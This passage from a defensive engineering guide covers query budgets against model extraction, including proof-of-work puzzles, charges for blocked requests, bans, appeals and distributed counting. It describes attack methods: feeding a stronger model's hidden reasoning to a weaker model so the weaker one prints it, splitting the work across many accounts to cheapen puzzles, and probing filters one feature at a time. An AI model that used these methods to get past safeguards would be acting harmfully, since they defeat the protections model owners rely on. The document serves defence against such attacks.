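If the owner resets a lifetime budget with every release, each update raises the total number of queries a user can make. Six releases in 180 days, with 900,000 queries each, would allow 5.4 million. A reset makes sense only to the extent that answers from the old version don't help anyone copy the new one, which the owner can measure with the same weights it uses for variants.

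Suppose the model owner in Example A replaces the model on day 120, when the hospitals have received 480,000 answers, and plans to keep the new version in service for 180 days. At normal demand, the hospitals would send another 720,000 queries in that time.

| Worth of an old answer compared with a new one | Carried forward | Total after 180 more days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.5 | 240,000 | 960,000 |
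| 0.25 | 120,000 | 840,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 720,000 |

The new version fits under the ceiling of 900,000 only if an answer from the old version is worth at most 0.375 of an answer from the new one. If it's worth more, the owner has to shorten the new version's life or protect against a smaller coalition. Continuing to sell the old version makes this harder, because the additional answers it gives count too.

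A low weight alone doesn't make a reset safe, because someone with a good copy of the old version may need far fewer new answers to update it than someone starting from scratch would need to copy the new version. Before resetting the count, the owner should estimate Q* again, using a copy of the old version as one of the starting models. If that copy catches up with the new version after 100,000 new answers, the ceiling for the new version must be below 100,000, even if the old answers are worth little as training data.

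### Reasoning passed to a weaker model

An attacker can also use one model to get at another's reasoning. Anthropic restricts customers from moving sessions or reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Without this restriction, an attacker could try to get around the stronger model's safeguards by having it solve a problem, passing the encrypted reasoning to a weaker model and tricking that model into printing it.

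At the success rates OpenAI reported from its tests, revealing the reasoning behind an earlier prompt would take about 270 times as many attempts with the newer model as with the older one. If the older model could read the newer one's reasoning, an attacker could avoid nearly all of that extra work. A separate budget for each model name would also count those attempts against the older model. The owner should count them against the asset that produced the reasoning.

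The restriction protects only hidden reasoning. A customer can still paste the stronger model's visible answers into a weaker model or a training set, so those answers must still count against the budget. The restriction can also make honest customers use more tokens when they plan a task with an expensive model and hand it to a cheaper one. The cheaper model receives the plan without the reasoning behind it and may have to redo some of that reasoning. This is another reason to leave hidden reasoning out of a customer's token budget.

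## Decide what happens when a budget runs out

A hospital in Example A that has grown by 10% uses up its 36,000 queries on day 164. A thief who sends ten queries a second with another hospital's key reaches the same limit in an hour. Both counters read 36,000, so the owner needs a response that stops the thief and harms the hospital as little as possible.

Only refusals and bans cap the number of answers, because a copier who puts up with slower or more expensive service can carry on past Q*. The owner should therefore use milder responses before a tenant reaches its limit and refuse further queries at the limit. Some campaigns, such as the one against OpenAI that Tom's Hardware describes, use so many accounts that none reaches a limit, so the owner also needs to respond to suspicious behaviour.

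### Eight responses compared

A third party who steals a customer's key can trigger any of the responses below against that customer. If the customer runs a public chatbot on the provider's model, anyone can trigger some of them by typing suspicious requests into the chatbot. The last column therefore lists the harm each response would cause if triggered this way.

| Response | Cost to an extractor | Cost to an honest heavy user | Harm if a third party triggers it |
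|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | A little attention | A false alarm |
| Slower service | Time, or more accounts | Delays at busy times | Urgent work waits |
| Less informative answers | More queries for the same copy | Lower quality or missing detail | Worse answers, perhaps unnoticed |
| Extra computation | Processor time | Processor time and delay | Hard puzzles for the victim |
| Higher price | Money, unless someone else pays | Money | An unexpected bill |
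| Identity check | A convincing false identity | Documents and waiting | Delay until the victim passes |
| Refusal | No more answers from that account | No service until the limit changes | An outage |
| Ban | A replacement account | Loss of service and perhaps saved work | An outage that lasts until an appeal succeeds |

Warnings work best when they include a forecast. The growing hospital sends 220 queries a day, so after a month the owner can warn it that its share will run out on day 164. That leaves the hospital more than four months to arrange an extension. A copier gains almost nothing from the warning, since it can already count its own queries.

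Slowing the service hurts a hospital more than a copier who can wait. At one query a minute, a hospital that submits 200 scans in the morning waits three hours and 20 minutes for the last result. A copier who queries all day at that speed still collects 1,440 answers, about seven times the hospital's normal use.

Removing confidence scores matters little to many customers and can make some models much harder to copy. Sending the query to a weaker model is riskier, because a doctor may trust the weaker answer as much as a normal one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a safer arrangement for requests that its filters block. If the customer has turned on fallback, another model can answer, and the response names that model. An owner who lowers the quality of answers at a limit should label them in the same way.

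### Extra computation that depends on leakage

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make callers solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The puzzle comes from HashCash, a method that Bitcoin also uses. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of ones and zeros. The server sends a piece of text, and the caller's computer tries different endings until the hash of the whole text starts with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

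The number of zeros depends on how much the caller's queries have leaked. To estimate this, the owner trains 50 or 250 separate models, called teachers, on its training data and has them vote on each query. If nearly all the teachers agree, the answer reveals little about the data. If they disagree, it reveals more. The server then sets the puzzle in four steps:

1. It adds up the leakage L from all the user's queries so far.
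2. It predicts the leakage E that an ordinary user would have caused with the same number of queries.
3. It calculates the difference x = |L − E| and sets the puzzle's solving time to aˣ, where the owner chooses a.
4. It converts that time into a number of zeros, using past measurements of how long puzzles take.

The researchers set a to 1.0075, so every additional 93 units of x double the solving time, equivalent to adding about one more zero. The formula doesn't depend on whether L is above or below E, so a hospital whose scans are unusually routine could also get harder puzzles.

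The next table gives the researchers' results for a classifier of everyday photographs that was itself 95.6% accurate. Each time is the total for all the queries in that row.

| Caller | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
| Copier with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
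| Copier with computer-generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Copier with photographs of the right kind | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

Dziedzic and colleagues summarise the slowdown as up to 100 times for attackers and up to twice for regular users, although some of their measurements exceed 100, such as the factor of 174 in the second row of the table. The last row is the most worrying because this copier made the best copy but barely had to wait. Its queries looked like an ordinary user's, and it also trained on 8,000 photographs that it never submitted. A rival with its own collection of chest scans would be in the same position against the diagnostic model.

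The delay is also less of an obstacle to someone with many machines than to a hospital with one old computer, which can't spread the work. A hundred computers could do the 23.9 hours of work in about 14 minutes. At an assumed price of five cents per machine-hour, this would cost about $1.20, and even the 34-day attack would cost only $41.

Splitting the attack among accounts also reduces the total work. If one account has x = 930, its next puzzle takes 1,024 times as long as one at x = 0. If the attacker divides the same excess among ten accounts, each has x = 93 and gets a puzzle that takes twice as long as one at x = 0. Solving all ten takes 20 times as long, instead of 1,024 times. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that their method still deters such attackers because every account has to solve puzzles, but the attackers do much less work in total.

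They also suggest setting each puzzle's difficulty by the leakage of the current query alone, which would remove the advantage of extra accounts. They left building and testing that version to future work. Under it, a referral centre would have to solve a harder puzzle for every unusual case, however few it sent.

A copier who can predict the leakage may avoid most of the work even with one account. In an additional test with a different leakage measure, the researchers gave a copier the exact leakage of every available query. Against a classifier of house numbers, choosing the 25,000 images with the lowest leakage cut the total time from 69 hours to just over four minutes, while the copy's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 88.3%. A real copier would find this harder, because they can estimate a query's leakage only after receiving the answer.

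Extra computation therefore works best against copiers who lack realistic inputs, and it can't replace a limit on answers. The owner should also cap the difficulty of the puzzles and reset it after confirming that someone has stolen a key. Otherwise, the thief's queries could leave the hospital with puzzles that take its computers hours to solve.

### Charging for blocked requests

A provider can raise the price as a customer approaches a limit, or charge for requests it refuses to answer. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The charge covers three categories of request, those that could enable biological harm, help develop competing AI models or extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic says it chose categories in which its filters wrongly block few harmless requests.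 The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around Anthropic's safeguards.

The charge may not deter a well-funded copier. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, 500,000 blocked requests of 400 tokens each would cost the copier $1,000, and a copier using stolen payment cards would pay nothing. An honest developer who submits 400,000 tokens of code would pay $2 for one mistaken block, a thousand times what the well-funded copier pays per blocked request.

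A customer can trigger these charges without knowing it. Anthropic warns that its filter for hidden reasoning may react to a standing instruction, or to a field labelled "reasoning" in the requested output. A developer who puts such a field in a template could have every request blocked, and be charged for each one, until someone notices. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt.

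Customers may also find it unfair to pay for blocked requests. A developer makes this complaint about Google's model in a forum post, *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, though no other source confirms the account. A provider could refund the first few blocked requests each month and charge only for repeated attempts. Attackers with thousands of accounts would also collect these refunds, but they would get no answers to the blocked requests.

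### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Charges are one of the defences Anthropic described in October 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* also lists account bans, usage caps and limits on moving reasoning between accounts. A two-stage classifier screens requests for attempts to extract the reasoning. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

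Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the new methods have reduced the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this means the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The figure doesn't cover the visible answers that an ordinary query budget counts, and it doesn't separate the effect of usage caps from that of filters or bans.

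A fall of this size would make extraction much more expensive, but might not stop attackers from making a useful copy. A campaign that once obtained one million reasoning traces would still get between 10,000 and 100,000. Muennighoff and colleagues used only about 1,000 to teach an existing model to reason. The measurement may also overstate the fall if attackers have switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic hasn't yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences.

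OpenAI's November result measures how often attacks succeeded in an internal test, not how much data attackers took. The success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2% for attacks on the reasoning behind an earlier prompt. For the current request, the average success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that OpenAI combined the results of six attacking models, which had no access to the target's internals. The attacks adapted to the target's responses.

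One of the six attacking models may have succeeded more often than the average. If five never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%, assuming equal numbers of attempts. OpenAI also changed several things between the two versions it compared. It trained the newer model to refuse extraction requests, added filters for inputs and outputs, and restricted the reuse of reasoning between conversations, models and organisations. The result is good evidence that these changes together stopped the attacks in the test, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

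Nobody outside the two companies is known to have checked either result. Both companies benefit if their models seem hard to copy, and both control the data an outside reviewer would need.

### From an error rate to people

Anthropic claims "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%" for its classifier, but The Straits Times, which quotes the rate, doesn't say what it is a share of. A false positive rate is usually the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks. By that definition, a rate of 0.1% would mean blocking 10,000 of every 10 million harmless requests. If the company instead meant the share of blocked requests that were harmless, one million blocked requests would include at most 1,000 mistakes. A customer should ask which meaning a provider intends before relying on the figure.

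Even on the usual reading, 10,000 blocked requests can affect far fewer than 10,000 people. Suppose 100,000 people send 100 honest requests each. If the errors fall at random, about 9,500 people have at least one request blocked, and most of them lose only one. But if the errors are concentrated on as few people as possible, 100 people lose every request. Errors probably cluster to some extent, because a researcher who works on model training sends similar requests all day.

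Many of the queries a filter blocks can also be honest, even if its error rate is low. In Example B, 12 attackers would send 6,000 of the service's one million daily queries. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the attackers' queries and 0.1% of everyone else's. It would block 5,940 attack queries and 994 honest ones, so about one blocked query in seven would come from an honest customer. That may be acceptable if the customer can rephrase the question, but it's too many to justify automatic bans.

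### Who bears the mistakes

AI researchers are more likely than most customers to be flagged by mistake because their ordinary work resembles what the provider wants to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger its filter meant to catch requests for help with competing models.

In November 2026, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology complained that Anthropic had restricted his research, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's article *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения*. He said that an openly available model generated his training examples and that he used Claude only to submit the jobs and analyse the results. He also said that Anthropic moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended active sessions and blocked work on training models. Anthropic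 hadn't commented, and nobody has corroborated his account or established what caused the restrictions. The headline refers to mass blocking, but the article describes only his case.

A small firm may depend on one provider for much of its work. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Its technology chief, Pato Molina, said staff also lost access to their software integrations and conversation histories. Anthropic said people had reviewed the automated findings, but didn't name the rule Belo had allegedly broken. Anthropic later restored access, and Molina described the ban as an apparent false positive. If his account is right, human review didn't prevent the mistake.

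Stricter rules for new accounts put recent customers at a disadvantage. Anthropic says its check for edited conversations, which on some models covers only new accounts, may affect software that shortens long conversations, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through. A start-up may therefore have to rewrite a program that an established competitor can leave alone. Anthropic offers replacements for common edits, and developers can choose to drop the reasoning instead of receiving an error, though this can greatly increase the number of output tokens they use.

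Identity checks also burden some users more than others. The educational users, security researchers and start-ups that Anthropic now checks more closely are often less able to withstand a long delay than a large company. A provider can give them a small query allowance while it checks their documents, as long as it counts those queries towards the total.

### Notice, appeal and emergency allowances

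The model's owner should tell customers how many queries they have left, when they are likely to run out and what will happen then. After a refusal or ban, it should also name the rule involved and explain how to challenge the decision. Attackers can use detailed notices to learn what a filter recognises, then change one feature at a time until their requests pass. The owner can safely publish exact query counts, but should be less specific about the signals it uses to detect extraction. Anthropic, for example, gives a broad category and a short explanation with most refusals. Developers can quote the request's ID when they contact support.

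Appeals need a deadline and a reviewer who can restore service. A provider that only suspects extraction can let the customer keep its guaranteed share during the appeal but withhold the common reserve. This limits the harm to a customer who was wrongly suspected, but it gives a real attacker more time to collect answers. If someone steals a customer's key, the provider should cancel it and issue a new one instead of banning the whole organisation.

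Attackers can also overwhelm the appeals process. If a provider bans 10,000 accounts in a week and all of them appeal, reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each case need 2,500 hours, which is a week's full-time work for more than 60 people. The provider could put customers with contracts or verified identities first, but new customers would wait longest. It would be better to allow one appeal per account and reserve some reviewers' time for new customers. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI shares signs of suspected extraction with other companies, so one provider's mistakes may spread to others. A provider that reverses a ban should therefore tell everyone who received the original warning.

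In a hospital, even a quick appeal can take too long, so the owner of the diagnostic model could set aside an emergency allowance of 2,000 queries for each of the 20 hospitals. These 40,000 queries would come out of the 180,000 in the common reserve, so the total would stay at 900,000. At 220 queries a day, the growing hospital's emergency allowance would last nine days after its ordinary share ran out, even if the rest of the reserve was empty. During that time, the owner could arrange a transfer from a hospital with unneeded queries.

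Someone inside a hospital who wanted to copy the model could call every query an emergency, and a thief could use up the emergency allowance before the hospital needed it. Requiring the owner's approval each time would prevent both but could delay a diagnosis. Instead, a named doctor could open the allowance with a separate password, and the owner could review its use the next day. The limit of 2,000 queries would restrict the damage until then.

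Example B's owner can't make the same promise to everyone. An emergency allowance of 1,000 queries for each of its 2,000 tenants would add two million answers, twice Q*. The owner would have to restrict the allowance to a few services, such as hospitals or emergency call centres, and verify them before an emergency occurs.

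## Test the design before and after launch

A well-designed budget can still fail if the software miscounts queries or gives a new account queries that nobody planned for. A reviewer can find many of these faults before launch by running simulated accounts against a test copy of the service. The model can return dummy answers because only the counting matters.

| Test | Inputs | Procedure | Pass mark |
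|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | One tenant's key and every tenant's guaranteed share | Send queries with the key until the service refuses them, then have all the other tenants use their shares | The service answers every query within the other tenants' shares |
| Coalition | Q* and everything an account can draw on | Let 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 accounts take all they can, and add up the answers | The sum stays below Q* for every coalition the owner means to guard against |
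| Demand | A record of normal traffic and each tenant's size | Replay the traffic and count refusals for small, medium and large tenants | No refusals in any group |

The drain test sets a standard close to Amazon's goal for shared systems, which is to make each client feel like the only tenant, according to alivedise's summary in *Tenant-Aware Rate Limiting and Quotas*. AWS's *How Amazon SQS fair queues work* describes a queue that serves quiet tenants first when one tenant takes a disproportionate share of capacity. A fair queue isn't enough to pass the drain test, because being served first doesn't help a tenant once the shared budget is empty.

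For the coalition test, the reviewer has to include everything that can raise an account's limit. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes how OpenAI lets users of two products buy credits to continue past their rate limits. If a query budget had a similar option, an account's allowance would be its limit plus all the credits it could buy. The reviewer should also try to open more accounts than the design permits, in case the software automatically gives each new one its own share.

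### Results for the two examples

For the demand test, suppose five small hospitals send 100 queries a day, ten medium ones send 200 and five large ones send 300. Together they still send 720,000 over 180 days. The table compares a shared total of 900,000, equal shares of 45,000 per hospital, and guaranteed shares of 36,000 per hospital with a common reserve of 180,000. All the results follow from these assumptions.

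| Test on Example A | Shared total | Equal shares | Guaranteed shares plus reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain: queries left for each other hospital | 0 | 45,000 | 36,000 |
| Coalition: 1 hospital | 900,000 | 45,000 | 216,000 |
| Coalition: 10 hospitals | 900,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
| Coalition: all 20 hospitals | 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Demand: refusals to small and medium hospitals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
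| Demand: refusals to large hospitals | 0 | 45,000 | 0 |
| Verdict if Q* is 1,000,000 | Fails drain test | Fails demand test | Passes all three |
| Verdict if Q* is 100,000 | Fails drain and coalition tests | Fails demand test, and coalition test from 3 hospitals | Fails coalition test from 1 hospital |

Equal shares fail because each large hospital needs 54,000 queries and runs out on day 150. The design with a reserve passes each test separately, but the reviewer should also run the drain and demand tests together. If a thief with a medium hospital's key empties the reserve on the first day, the five large hospitals each lose 18,000 queries, a third of what they need. Limiting each hospital to 36,000 queries from the reserve solves this, because the thief then leaves 144,000 and the large hospitals need only 90,000.

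In Example B, each account can make 90,000 queries. The design passes when tested with one account, which collects 90,000 answers, and with ten, which collect 900,000. It fails with a hundred accounts, which collect 9 million, and with a thousand, which collect 90 million. It first fails at twelve accounts, which testing only these round numbers would miss.

If Q* is really 100,000, Example B fails at the second account. In Example A, any one hospital could exceed Q* by drawing on the shared total or the uncapped reserve. The cap would limit one hospital to 72,000 answers, but two together could collect 144,000.

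The drain and demand results don't change, because they depend on the budgets and the traffic, not Q*. If the owner cut the ceiling to 90,000 in response, separate shares would still isolate the hospitals, but every design would have to refuse at least seven in eight normal queries. With a poor estimate of Q*, a reviewer can therefore be confident about isolation but not about protection from extraction.

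### What to watch in service

AWS's *How do you prevent one tenant from adversely impacting the experience of another tenant?* recommends tracking each tenant's activity and comparing it with system load. This comparison identifies tenants who slow the service for others but can miss a drained query budget, so the owner also needs to measure the budget itself.

The most important measure is the gap between Q* and the number of answers the largest plausible coalition has collected. The measure is only as accurate as the provider's knowledge of which accounts work together. Suppose 12 attack accounts in Example B each send 500 queries a day, and the provider has linked only four of them. The 12 accounts pass the Q* of one million answers on day 167, but the provider's figures show a coalition with 334,000 answers and a gap of 666,000. The gap is also misleading if a better attack has lowered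 Q* since the owner last estimated it.

The owner should monitor the tenant with the least guaranteed share left, because the total across all tenants can hide a shortage. With the traffic from the demand test, the five large hospitals finish their guaranteed queries on day 120, when a third of all guaranteed queries are still unused. The owner should also check any tenant whose use falls suddenly, because its software may have stopped working.

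Refusals per tenant show shortages more directly. In the equal-share design, the service refuses 6% of all queries over the 180 days, but 17% of those from large hospitals and none from the others. Zero refusals can also be a bad sign, because someone who copies the model slowly enough never reaches a limit. Refusal counts also understate a shortage when a customer's program stops sending queries after the first refusal.

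Error codes can mislead anyone counting refusals. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the problem lasted 1 hour 58 minutes and that pay-as-you-go customers mostly received error 429, the code its guidance gives for an exceeded quota. A customer could easily have concluded that it had exceeded its own quota.

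### Jain's fairness index

Engineers often summarise how evenly a system treats its users with an index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation* (1984):

f = (Σxᵢ)² / (n × Σxᵢ²).

Here n is the number of users and xᵢ is what user i receives. The index is 1 when everyone receives the same amount and 1/n when one user receives everything. In the paper's example, $20 is divided among 100 people by giving $2 each to ten of them. The index is 20² / (100 × 40) = 0.1, the fraction of people who received anything.

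Jain and colleagues leave the choice of x to the user of the index, and that choice matters a great deal for a query budget. If x is the number of answers, the index for Example A's varied hospitals is 0.89 when the service answers every query. It rises to 0.92 under equal shares, because refusing queries from the large hospitals makes the numbers of answers more even.

It is better to let x be the fraction of its demand that each hospital receives, which Jain and colleagues also suggest. Full service then scores 1. Under equal shares, 15 hospitals receive everything they ask for and five receive 83.3%, so the index is

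19.167² / (20 × 18.472) = 0.994.

That looks almost perfect, although the service has refused 45,000 queries. The index can hide much worse failures:

| What happens | Index |
|---|---|
| The service refuses every query from 1 of 20 hospitals | 0.95 |
| Two thirds of hospitals receive half their demand and the rest receive all of it | 0.89 |
| Every hospital receives a tenth of its demand | 1.00 |

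Jain and colleagues prove that 0.89 is the lowest possible score when no user receives more than twice as much as another. An alarm set at 0.85 would therefore miss every failure in which some users receive up to twice as much as others.

*A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) objects that the index favours giving everyone the same proportion of their demand, even when another division would suit the problem better. Suppose, for example, that one of 20 hospitals is a copier that asks for 900,000 queries and receives 72,000, while the others receive all they need. The index falls to 0.96, and the owner could raise it by giving the copier more. The owner should report the index together with the smallest fraction any verified customer received, and never treat the index as evidence about extraction.

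### When several servers keep the count

The calculations so far assume one exact counter, but a large service runs on many servers, which must share a count of each tenant's usage. Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues studied the same problem for network traffic in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (2007). Suppose a company with ten sites wants to limit a service to 100 megabits a second. If each site enforces the full limit, the total can reach 1,000, but if each enforces a tenth of it, the service can't use its whole allowance unless traffic is spread evenly.

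With three servers in Example A, allowing each hospital its full budget of 36,000 queries on every server would let the 20 hospitals collect 2.16 million answers. Splitting that budget into 12,000 queries per server would cut off a hospital that normally uses only one server.

Raghavan and colleagues had the limiters exchange information and move capacity to where customers needed it. They tested this on ten web servers across North America. When demand shifted to four of the servers, giving each server a fixed tenth of the limit left the other six servers' shares unused, while one of the new methods let traffic reach the full limit, with occasional bursts above it. The researchers point out that such a system can't be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because information takes time to travel. Occasional bursts do little harm to a network, but they matter more for a query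 budget because the extra answers can't be taken back.

When updates are late, a tenant can exceed its budget by roughly its query rate multiplied by the delay. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* recommends that each server check a customer's quota about once a second. At that interval, a thief who sends ten queries a second could exceed the budget by about ten queries. If the servers reported only once an hour, the thief could send an extra 36,000, equal to another hospital's entire guaranteed share.

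Servers can also lose counts permanently. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) gives an example in which two servers both read a counter at 31, add one and write back 32, although the correct total is 33. An attacker could try to cause this by sending many queries at once. Servers can prevent it by reading, checking and increasing the counter in one step that no other server can interrupt. Counts can still be lost if the machine holding the counter confirms an update and crashes before copying it to a backup.

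Guan would rather lose a few counts than turn away legitimate traffic during a fault. This is reasonable for a limit that resets every minute, but under a lifetime budget the errors accumulate. If the service lost one count in ten, users would have received one million answers by the time the counter showed 900,000. The owner can catch this by regularly comparing the counter with a separate log of answers.

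Ready-made quotas may also be inexact. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes that product's limits as targets rather than guaranteed ceilings. In another guide, AWS warns customers not to rely on such quotas to control costs or block access. An owner who uses these quotas to share capacity still needs a stricter counter for the extraction budget. The reviewer should also repeat the coalition test with accounts that query every server at once.

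If the servers lose all contact with one another, each may continue as if it had the whole allowance. Raghavan and colleagues propose that each limiter reduce its limit as others disconnect, until it enforces only an equal share of the total limit. For a lifetime budget, the servers have to divide what is left. If the hospitals have used 600,000 of their 900,000 queries, each of three disconnected servers can safely allow 100,000 more, not 300,000. Raghavan and colleagues left deliberate attacks on the limiters to future work.

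### When the counter fails

If the counter stops responding, the service can fail open, which means answering everyone, or fail closed, which means refusing everyone. Google Cloud recommends failing open because its rate limits exist to prevent overload and share capacity, and most customers stay below them. Its quota system regularly returns a few deliberate errors so that no service comes to depend on it. If an extraction budget followed this advice, every such error would let through uncounted queries.

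In June 2025, Google's quota system failed closed and caused an outage across many Google services. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. A policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that checks quotas, so customers' requests failed. Engineers finished disabling the faulty check within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. Google promised to redesign the system so that it fails open.

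Suppose Example A's counter fails for 2 hours 40 minutes. Failing closed would refuse about 440 ordinary queries, some of them perhaps urgent. Failing open would let a thief who sends ten queries a second collect 96,000 uncounted answers. If users later drew the full 900,000, the real total would be 996,000, just below Q*, and a second such failure could push it above Q*. Either policy also gives someone a reason to crash the counter, to copy the model if it fails open or to shut out the hospitals if it fails closed.

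The owner can limit both risks by giving each server a small allowance in advance. If each of three servers holds 200 queries for each hospital, the central counter has already deducted all 12,000. During a failure, one server's allowance lasts a hospital about a normal day, and a thief with the hospital's key can collect at most 600 answers across the three servers. Once the allowance is gone, the server refuses further queries. Example B's owner has less reason to fail closed because its budgets can't stop a large coalition, but each server should still enforce its own rate limit.

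The reviewer should disconnect the counter during all three tests, then restore it. Google had rolled out the faulty code region by region, but nobody noticed the fault because no policy had triggered it yet. When the servers in the large region restarted together, they overloaded the database they depended on. A useful test therefore includes blank or damaged budget records and restarts every server at once.
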